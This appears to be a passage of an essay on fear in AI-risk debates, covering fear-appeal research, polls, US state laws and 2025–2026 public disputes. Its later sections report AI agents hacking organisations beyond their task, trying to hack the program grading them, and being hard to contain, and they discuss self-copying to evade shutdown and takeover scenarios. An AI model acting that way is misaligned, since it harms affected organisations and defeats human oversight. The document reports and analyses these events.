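These studies have important gaps. About four fifths of the samples concerned health. Researchers checked whether people felt afraid in only 71 of the 248 samples, so some messages may have worked by informing people rather than frightening them. Behaviour is also harder to change than opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Some researchers still think fear appeals work only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. A hopeful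 message might do better than a frightening one. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an analysis of 93 studies in which people responded better to messages about the benefits of preventing a disease than to messages about the harms of failing to prevent it.

If the findings apply to AI, they pose a problem for people who warn of extinction. A smoker can reduce the risk by quitting, but one letter to a legislator changes almost nothing, and experts disagree about which policies would help. A campaigner would probably persuade more people by asking them to support a particular bill and explaining how it would reduce the danger than by describing extinction in more detail. Readers could also check the explanation.

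### Jobs and children against extinction

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages.

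Of the six kinds of message, those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

This kind of test gives only relative scores, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to sign a petition. Nobody was asked to sign anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, and a single message can affect a theme's score, as when one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist pulled down the whole mental health theme.

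Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people turn away from reminders of death, but acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the same psychological theory and found no support for them. Messages that used the word "death" still persuaded people. A simpler explanation is that most people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the extinction of humanity.

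Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules. They recommend talking about nearer harms first, in the hope that the resulting laws will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Testing and audits could help with both nearer harms and catastrophe, so the strategy is reasonable if campaigners are open about it. But the researchers also recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", shortly after explaining that a teenager's suicide can lead people to overestimate how common such cases are. A campaigner who relies on that mistake is manipulating people, even if every story is true. Campaigners can avoid this by also saying how rare such cases are, as far as anyone knows.

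Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that reading about extinction didn't make people care less about nearer harms, which suggests that campaigners needn't choose between the two.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people could fill in an anonymous survey about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

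*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject.

| How much people had heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
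|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers may have moved most in the table because fear works on people who know little about the subject, or because they were reasoning well and more of what they heard was new to them. The survey had no question about whether respondents were afraid, so its results can't separate the two explanations. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

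The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. People who choose to spend an evening on this subject may be more open to the argument than most, so the talk might have changed a random audience's views less. It might also have changed them more, since a random audience would have started with lower estimates and heard more that was new.

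The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who also co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. The second survey came immediately after the event, so it could not measure whether the change lasted even a week.

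### Who supports regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by asking how far people agreed that AI would harm them, other Americans or future generations, or cause extinction. After adjusting for trust, age, politics and several other factors, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down and 0.59 higher on support for banning its most advanced forms. People who trusted government more also tended to support both policies more, but this link was much weaker.

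This is weaker evidence that fear produces support for regulation than it seems, for two reasons. Someone can agree that AI is dangerous without feeling afraid. And someone who simply dislikes AI may agree with every negative statement about it in a survey and also want it banned, as the affect heuristic predicts, so dislike could explain both answers. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need an experiment that changes people's sense of the risk and then measures what they want done.

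Part of people's worry about AI may have little to do with AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their views of AI and put 29% in the most alarmed group. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it considered speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads. Some people may worry more about everything, or may notice more of the real dangers around them.

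*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. Two people who are equally afraid of AI may therefore disagree about a new law because one of them thinks the existing rules are enough.

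### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 American adults. Most were worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use it to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, even though the more common wish was to slow down.

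In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Young adults were more concerned than people over 60.

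In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China. Voters were divided over who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

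People can tell a pollster that human control is very important without having to give anything up for it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in a 2025 survey of five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Voters may want AI regulation and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

Questions that ask for the probability of doom are even harder to interpret. The Harvard survey offered seven ranges, and only two of them were below 20%. People who have never thought about the number may assume that the middle option, here 40–60% ("roughly a coin flip"), is a normal answer. Many people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Before the talk, the Harvard audience's average confidence in their answers was 2.7 out of 5. Respondents were also told to assume that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies, so their answers weren't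 forecasts of what will happen.

Someone who really expected a 50% chance of extinction would have reason to rethink their savings, career and vote. Some people do, but a poll can't distinguish them from people who chose 50% only because it was the middle option. Questions that don't ask for a probability can also mislead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI between "always an opportunity" and "always a risk". A person who expects both medical breakthroughs and disasters has to answer near the middle, as does a person who expects neither. Pollsters learn more when they ask what people would give up, such as whether they would accept a five-year delay to new medicines in return for stricter testing.

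### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main duties in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | What the largest developers must do |
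|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Follow similar rules and, from 2028, have an independent auditor check them every year |

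In a safety framework, a company explains how it will assess and limit the worst dangers of its systems. In California, these dangers include an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

When legislators panic, they tend to act within weeks of a shocking event, with little time to consider the drawbacks. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11. The state AI laws took longer. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of academics for advice, and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and the governor negotiated changes before signing it in December.

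The content of the laws doesn't suggest panic either. None of the three bans AI systems of a particular size or ability. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely avoids the problem Marc Andreessen described, where a safety rule drives small competitors out of business. Disclosure rules are also fairly easy to repeal, and they produce information that would help legislators decide whether to strengthen or relax them. The bans on AI therapy tools that Kevin Frazier criticised are closer to what critics of fear have in mind, because they take a product away before anyone has shown how well it works. Even those bans could be justified if the tools are dangerous enough.

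Fear may have influenced these laws even though they are restrained, since legislators might never have taken up the subject if nobody had been alarmed. The restraint doesn't show that legislators were calm, because AI companies lobbied hard and may have prevented stricter rules. Someone who thinks the danger is large could reasonably call the laws too weak, because a company can publish a poor framework and still release its system. It is also not yet known how legislators would respond to an AI accident that killed thousands of people.

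### Whether mistaken fear should count in a democracy

If most voters want AI to slow down because of mistaken fears, it isn't obvious that their government should ignore them. When a competent adult refuses an operation because of a misunderstanding, even a silly one, the doctor should explain the mistake but may not operate unless the patient agrees. People who would have to live with the risks of AI can claim a similar right to decide, since nobody asked them whether companies should try to build superintelligence.

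The comparison is imperfect because a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects himself, while voters who slow down AI also affect people who want it, including some who might die waiting for a treatment it could have helped find. The more a policy harms other people, the less a mistaken fear can justify it. A frightened majority can reasonably insist that companies publish their test results, but no amount of public fear justifies locking up a minority, as the United States did with Japanese Americans.

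Sunstein's advice to respond to people's values and not to their errors works well when the public is clearly wrong. The measles vaccine doesn't cause autism, so even if most voters fear that it does, a government should answer their questions and not restrict the vaccine. But specialists disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, so officials who dismiss the public's fear of it as an error are choosing a side in an unsettled dispute.

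Some public fears about AI involve value judgements that experts can't settle with facts. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the pollsters that his greatest worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. An economist could tell him how soon self-driving trucks are likely to arrive, but not whether cheaper freight is worth the loss of his livelihood. That is a question about fairness, and Sabine Roeser thinks lay people's emotions can help to answer such questions. Theusch also said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If the public has no say in how fast AI develops, he is right about his lack of control, even if he is wrong about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

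If public opinion should count in a democracy, it also limits what frightened people can ask for. A campaigner who wants to halt all AI development can't cite the autumn polls as a mandate, because very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. There was slight support for banning only superintelligence. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used, the average answer to a ban on AI smarter than humans was 4.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. A government that wanted to rely on this support would first need to tell voters what they would give up under the ban and ask them again.

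## How the charge of emotion has been answered in practice

Voters learn about AI's dangers largely from public arguments in which people accuse each other of fear-mongering, panic or bad faith. In October 2025 and January 2026, prominent people in AI argued about who was frightened and why, but offered little new evidence about the danger. The September 2026 argument had new evidence to draw on, because AI agents had by then broken into several organisations' computer systems.

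### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks responded to Jack Clark's speech about appropriate fear by writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

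Sacks made one claim about Anthropic's motive and another about the effect of state laws. Clark had said that AI systems were quickly becoming more capable and that nobody could fully explain or predict them. In that post, Sacks didn't dispute either point.

Dario Amodei answered a week later in a public statement. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them, and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This was a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, because anyone can check the exemption in the law. It couldn't settle the question of motive, since a company trying to capture its regulators would also deny doing so.

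In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), the journalist Reed Albergotti drew on his many years of weighing what companies say when he wrote that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought the real dispute was about the technology, which can do some very hard tasks and still fail at simple ones. Sacks thought that predictions of AI destroying humanity had been wrong and that the technology was improving gradually. Clark thought that AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster. Evidence can help settle that disagreement, but nobody can measure Clark's sincerity.

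Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, accepted that Anthropic's staff were worried but still criticised the company, arguing that when a company known for safety builds advanced AI, it makes building AI seem acceptable for everyone else. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, replied that Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but he too thought it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. So even if Sacks's charge against Clark is false, Clark could still be wrong to build the systems that frighten him.

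### Amodei rejects "doomerism"

Three months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei made a similar charge against other people who worry about AI. He urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent, using language that resembled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He thought this made a political backlash inevitable.

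Yet the essay is itself a grave warning. Amodei asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. He thought a competent security official might call this the most serious threat in a century, and he thought AI could soon create a similar situation.

He also rejected the most pessimistic view, that training will inevitably lead AI systems to seek power. He said this view rests on a vague argument about incentives, not a proof, and assumes that a system pursues one narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers have found that AI systems pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from what people have written. He still thought a system might become dangerous in some stranger way, for example by concluding that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else.

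Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, liked much of the essay but strongly objected to this part. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls "doomerism" a slur and says that Amodei was "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". He points out that any accurate description of very powerful AI will sound like science fiction, and that Amodei opened his essay with a scene from the film *Contact*. He also thinks that writing "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover", as Amodei did, makes the warning easier to ignore for people who would rather not listen.

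Mowshowitz is right about the label "quasi-religious", which describes how people sound and gives no reason to think they are mistaken. Amodei also didn't say whom he meant, so readers couldn't check whether those people had evidence. Another critic, Harlan Stewart, complained that this let Amodei portray his critics as crazy without answering any of them.

Mowshowitz also rejects Amodei's claim about narrow goals. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because power would help it get either. This is a good reply to that claim, but it doesn't answer Amodei's broader point that people have often failed to predict from theory how AI systems will behave. If theory is that unreliable, though, optimists can't use it to show the systems will be safe.

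They also disagreed about the cause of the backlash. Mowshowitz blamed both a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests and people who thought the danger must be exaggerated because nobody had died yet. He admitted that his own side had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Neither tested his explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction did worst, which gives Amodei some support, but they measured what would make people act, and Mowshowitz also cared whether people understand the danger.

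Amodei wrote that much stronger government action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Mowshowitz agreed that very costly measures need better evidence, but complained that Anthropic had used such arguments against modest measures, including the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Amodei had at least said what would change his mind, and eight months later he said he had changed it.

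### Nine days in September 2026

Most of the best-known statements came between 8 and 16 September 2026.

- On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary.
- Evan Hubinger soon replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about a superintelligence that AI systems might produce by improving themselves.
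- On 10 September President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about the pace of AI, only about failing to win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*.
- On 11 September Joe Benton said that he too had resigned from Anthropic, two weeks earlier. He warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.
- On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow down.
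- On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". In posts quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
- On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that if the people developing AI think it is time to slow down, "we should think so too". Il Foglio's *With AI, slowing down can be harmful* (2026) quotes her speech.

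Google DeepMind researcher Bilal Chughtai resigned and wrote that humanity might be running out of time, and his colleague Josh Engels announced that he had left for the testing group METR, according to The Free Press Journal.

### The evidence behind the warnings

Much of this was testimony, but some rested on events outsiders could investigate. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes two such events. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking skills. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access.

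Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, had sacrificed themselves for the group, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His argument has four steps:

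1. AI agents have already attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack.
2. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable.
3. Developers may not correct such behaviour before much more capable agents exist.
4. So within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The first step is well supported, since OpenAI disclosed the attack and METR investigated it independently. Outsiders can see new AI systems when companies release them, but the companies hold much of the evidence about what is speeding up progress. The third step is a guess about how well safety research will go. Amodei's forecast has a date, so by September 2027 it should be clearer whether he was right. The damage it describes to computers and the economy is enormous but falls far short of human extinction.

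Hubinger's 10% has less support. If the risk from present models is low, nearly all of his estimate concerns systems nobody has built. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Anthropic's August risk report also described the risk as low, but the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before and saw early signs that progress might be accelerating. That loss of confidence is a reason to worry more, but it doesn't imply any particular number.

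Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning to make sure such a system does what people intend, and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, rightly stresses that Hubinger leads this work. His admission is better evidence than his percentage, because he is in a good position to know whether a plan exists and Anthropic could have contradicted him by publishing one.

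Coxon offered less that anyone could check. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, not that it was fake. Without the alarming phrases, he was still claiming that companies are trying to build self-improving AI, that they don't understand it well enough, and that each continues because it expects its rivals to be less careful. Those claims would be just as important if he had made them calmly.

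### What the replies attacked

Trump disputed the danger itself, unlike Sacks in his post about Clark. Before he called it a hoax, he told a reporter that people would always have "a little gear" to stop the machines. Coxon's answer, which he gave to CBS News, was that an AI system might copy itself to other computers over the internet, so unplugging one machine wouldn't stop it. They disagreed about whether an off switch would work, which engineers can study.

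Trump's other posts were mostly about motives. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. It's a good question, but it weakens the theory that AI companies are using fear to get rules that favour them. Sacks and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya held that theory, according to Il Foglio. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks had also spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election. Sacks's demand that Anthropic postpone its sale of shares until someone had investigated Coxon's claims was more useful, because an investigation could produce evidence whatever his reason for wanting one.

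Many people asked why the companies kept building AI if they thought it might kill everyone. Samuel Marks cited commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. He also wrote that many employees desperately wanted to slow down, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). His answer explains how someone could sincerely fear AI and still work on it, but it doesn't justify doing that work.

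Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe predictions of extinction may miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. A year earlier he had vouched for Clark's sincerity, which is consistent with this warning because sincere people can be wrong. His advice against blind belief is sound, but by then people could examine the summer's incidents instead of relying on belief.

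Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026) makes a better argument than its title suggests. Lind thinks existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. He sees AI as a set of tools that people use for different purposes in medicine, commerce or defence, not as a single thing to regulate. He cites Lina Khan, who pointed out that AI companies aren't exempt from existing laws. But Khan also wanted officials to pursue new measures alongside those laws, so she agrees with him less than he implies.

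Lind's approach works well for a faulty medical chatbot, because a health regulator already has reason to examine it. It works less well for the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test before there was a product for any particular industry. Hacking is already a crime, but prosecutors usually have to show that a person meant to do it. Lind could propose changing the law to cover such cases. He and Amodei would then be arguing about which rules are missing, without needing to accuse each other of being frightened.

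Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blamed effective altruism for the alarm. He argued that its followers were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, and compared them to Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give his cryptocurrency fortune to protect humanity and went to prison for fraud. According to The Free Press Journal, Sankar thought people could use the movement's language to hide self-interest. Some people may do that, and the movement might help explain why many safety researchers began to worry early, but Bankman-Fried's crimes have no bearing on what OpenAI's agents did.

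### Critics who asked how it would happen

Other critics asked how AI would cause a catastrophe. According to The Next Web, Gary Marcus regarded cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed everyone. This is a fair challenge to Coxon and Hubinger, who had predicted that outcome without describing how it might happen.

Some people did propose mechanisms. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* describes a scenario in which an AI system secretly spreads a bioweapon and later triggers it with a chemical spray, and another in which it tricks two nuclear powers into war. Nate Soares told Scripps News that a self-improving system might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory, so it wouldn't need to trick a person into helping. Eric Xing's objection still applies, because a laboratory without people would also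 have to get every step right. Soares and others have partly met the demand for a mechanism, but they haven't shown that any of these scenarios is likely.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, put extinction from AI in the same category as an alien invasion. In Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he calls it a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of films and science fiction. He contrasts it with biological and nuclear war, which he considers real risks. But these are two of the ways people fear AI could kill us, so he would need to explain why AI couldn't help cause them. The comparison with aliens also leaves out that AI systems exist and have already attacked companies.

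The psychologist Steven Pinker made the more substantial objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase until a machine knows everything. He argued that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later systems will eventually surpass people. This is enough to show that AI can keep improving without becoming all-knowing. Pinker's point about experiments matters more for the bioweapon scenarios, since even a brilliant system might need months of laboratory work that people could notice. Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, which had no bearing on his own argument.

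### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

At first, the two governments that mattered most, those of the United States and China, did not want to slow down. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper was attacking Amodei's motive, as Sacks had. It had some grounds, because Amodei does want the United States to stay ahead of China, but his motive doesn't show whether a slower pace would be safer.

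Trump then shifted his position, promising on 19 September an "AI Force" that would look for bad uses of AI while helping the industry to grow. Leading companies later promised at the White House to police themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission began to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the notes to Shapira, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. About two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

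Trump had gone from denying the danger to accepting some protection against it. He might have been responding to the summer's incidents, to the companies or to worried voters, and his public remarks don't show which.

Amodei became more specific over the same period. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a useful correction to Hubinger's percentage, which can make extinction sound like a fact about the technology.

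On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

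This report is still testimony, and its phrase "many employees" does not come from a survey. But the employees were worried about existing models that their companies had tested. Such tests give fairly quick feedback, so the employees' unease deserves more trust than a forecast of extinction. Outsiders may also be able to check it, since Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators, who could compare what employees fear with what the tests found.

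### The same uses of fear on both sides

People on both sides used fear as a premise in their arguments and as a way to persuade others. They also relied on other people's fear or calm as testimony, and offered psychological explanations for their opponents' beliefs.

| Role of fear | People who took the warnings seriously | People who resisted a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Some journalists called the warnings "self-evidently scary" and said Congress needed to know about them | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won |
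| Testimony | Von der Leyen said Europe should want to slow down if developers do | Trump said that everything was "going to be fine" |
| Persuasion | Coxon asked researchers to consider what the next few years would "feel like" | Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI |
| Cause of a belief | Mowshowitz blamed the backlash on economic interests and complacency | Sankar blamed an ideology, and Kaplan blamed films |

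The journalists in the first row, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios, admitted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". But they had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies who seemed increasingly worried and had seen models that the public hadn't, and they thought it would be reckless to ignore them. That is a good reason to investigate, but von der Leyen went further and treated the developers' opinion as a reason to slow down.

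Bessent's statement received much less scrutiny than Coxon's, although the two are similar. According to TheWrap, he told Breitbart that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". He was describing an outcome so bad that its probability hardly seems to count, and critics accuse people who fear extinction of doing the same. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was also among the presidential advisers most worried about an unchecked explosion in AI's abilities.

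China might well use a lead in AI to do great harm. But officials who ask Coxon how AI would kill everyone should also ask Bessent what China would do with such a lead, how likely that is, and how much a slower pace in America would add to the risk.
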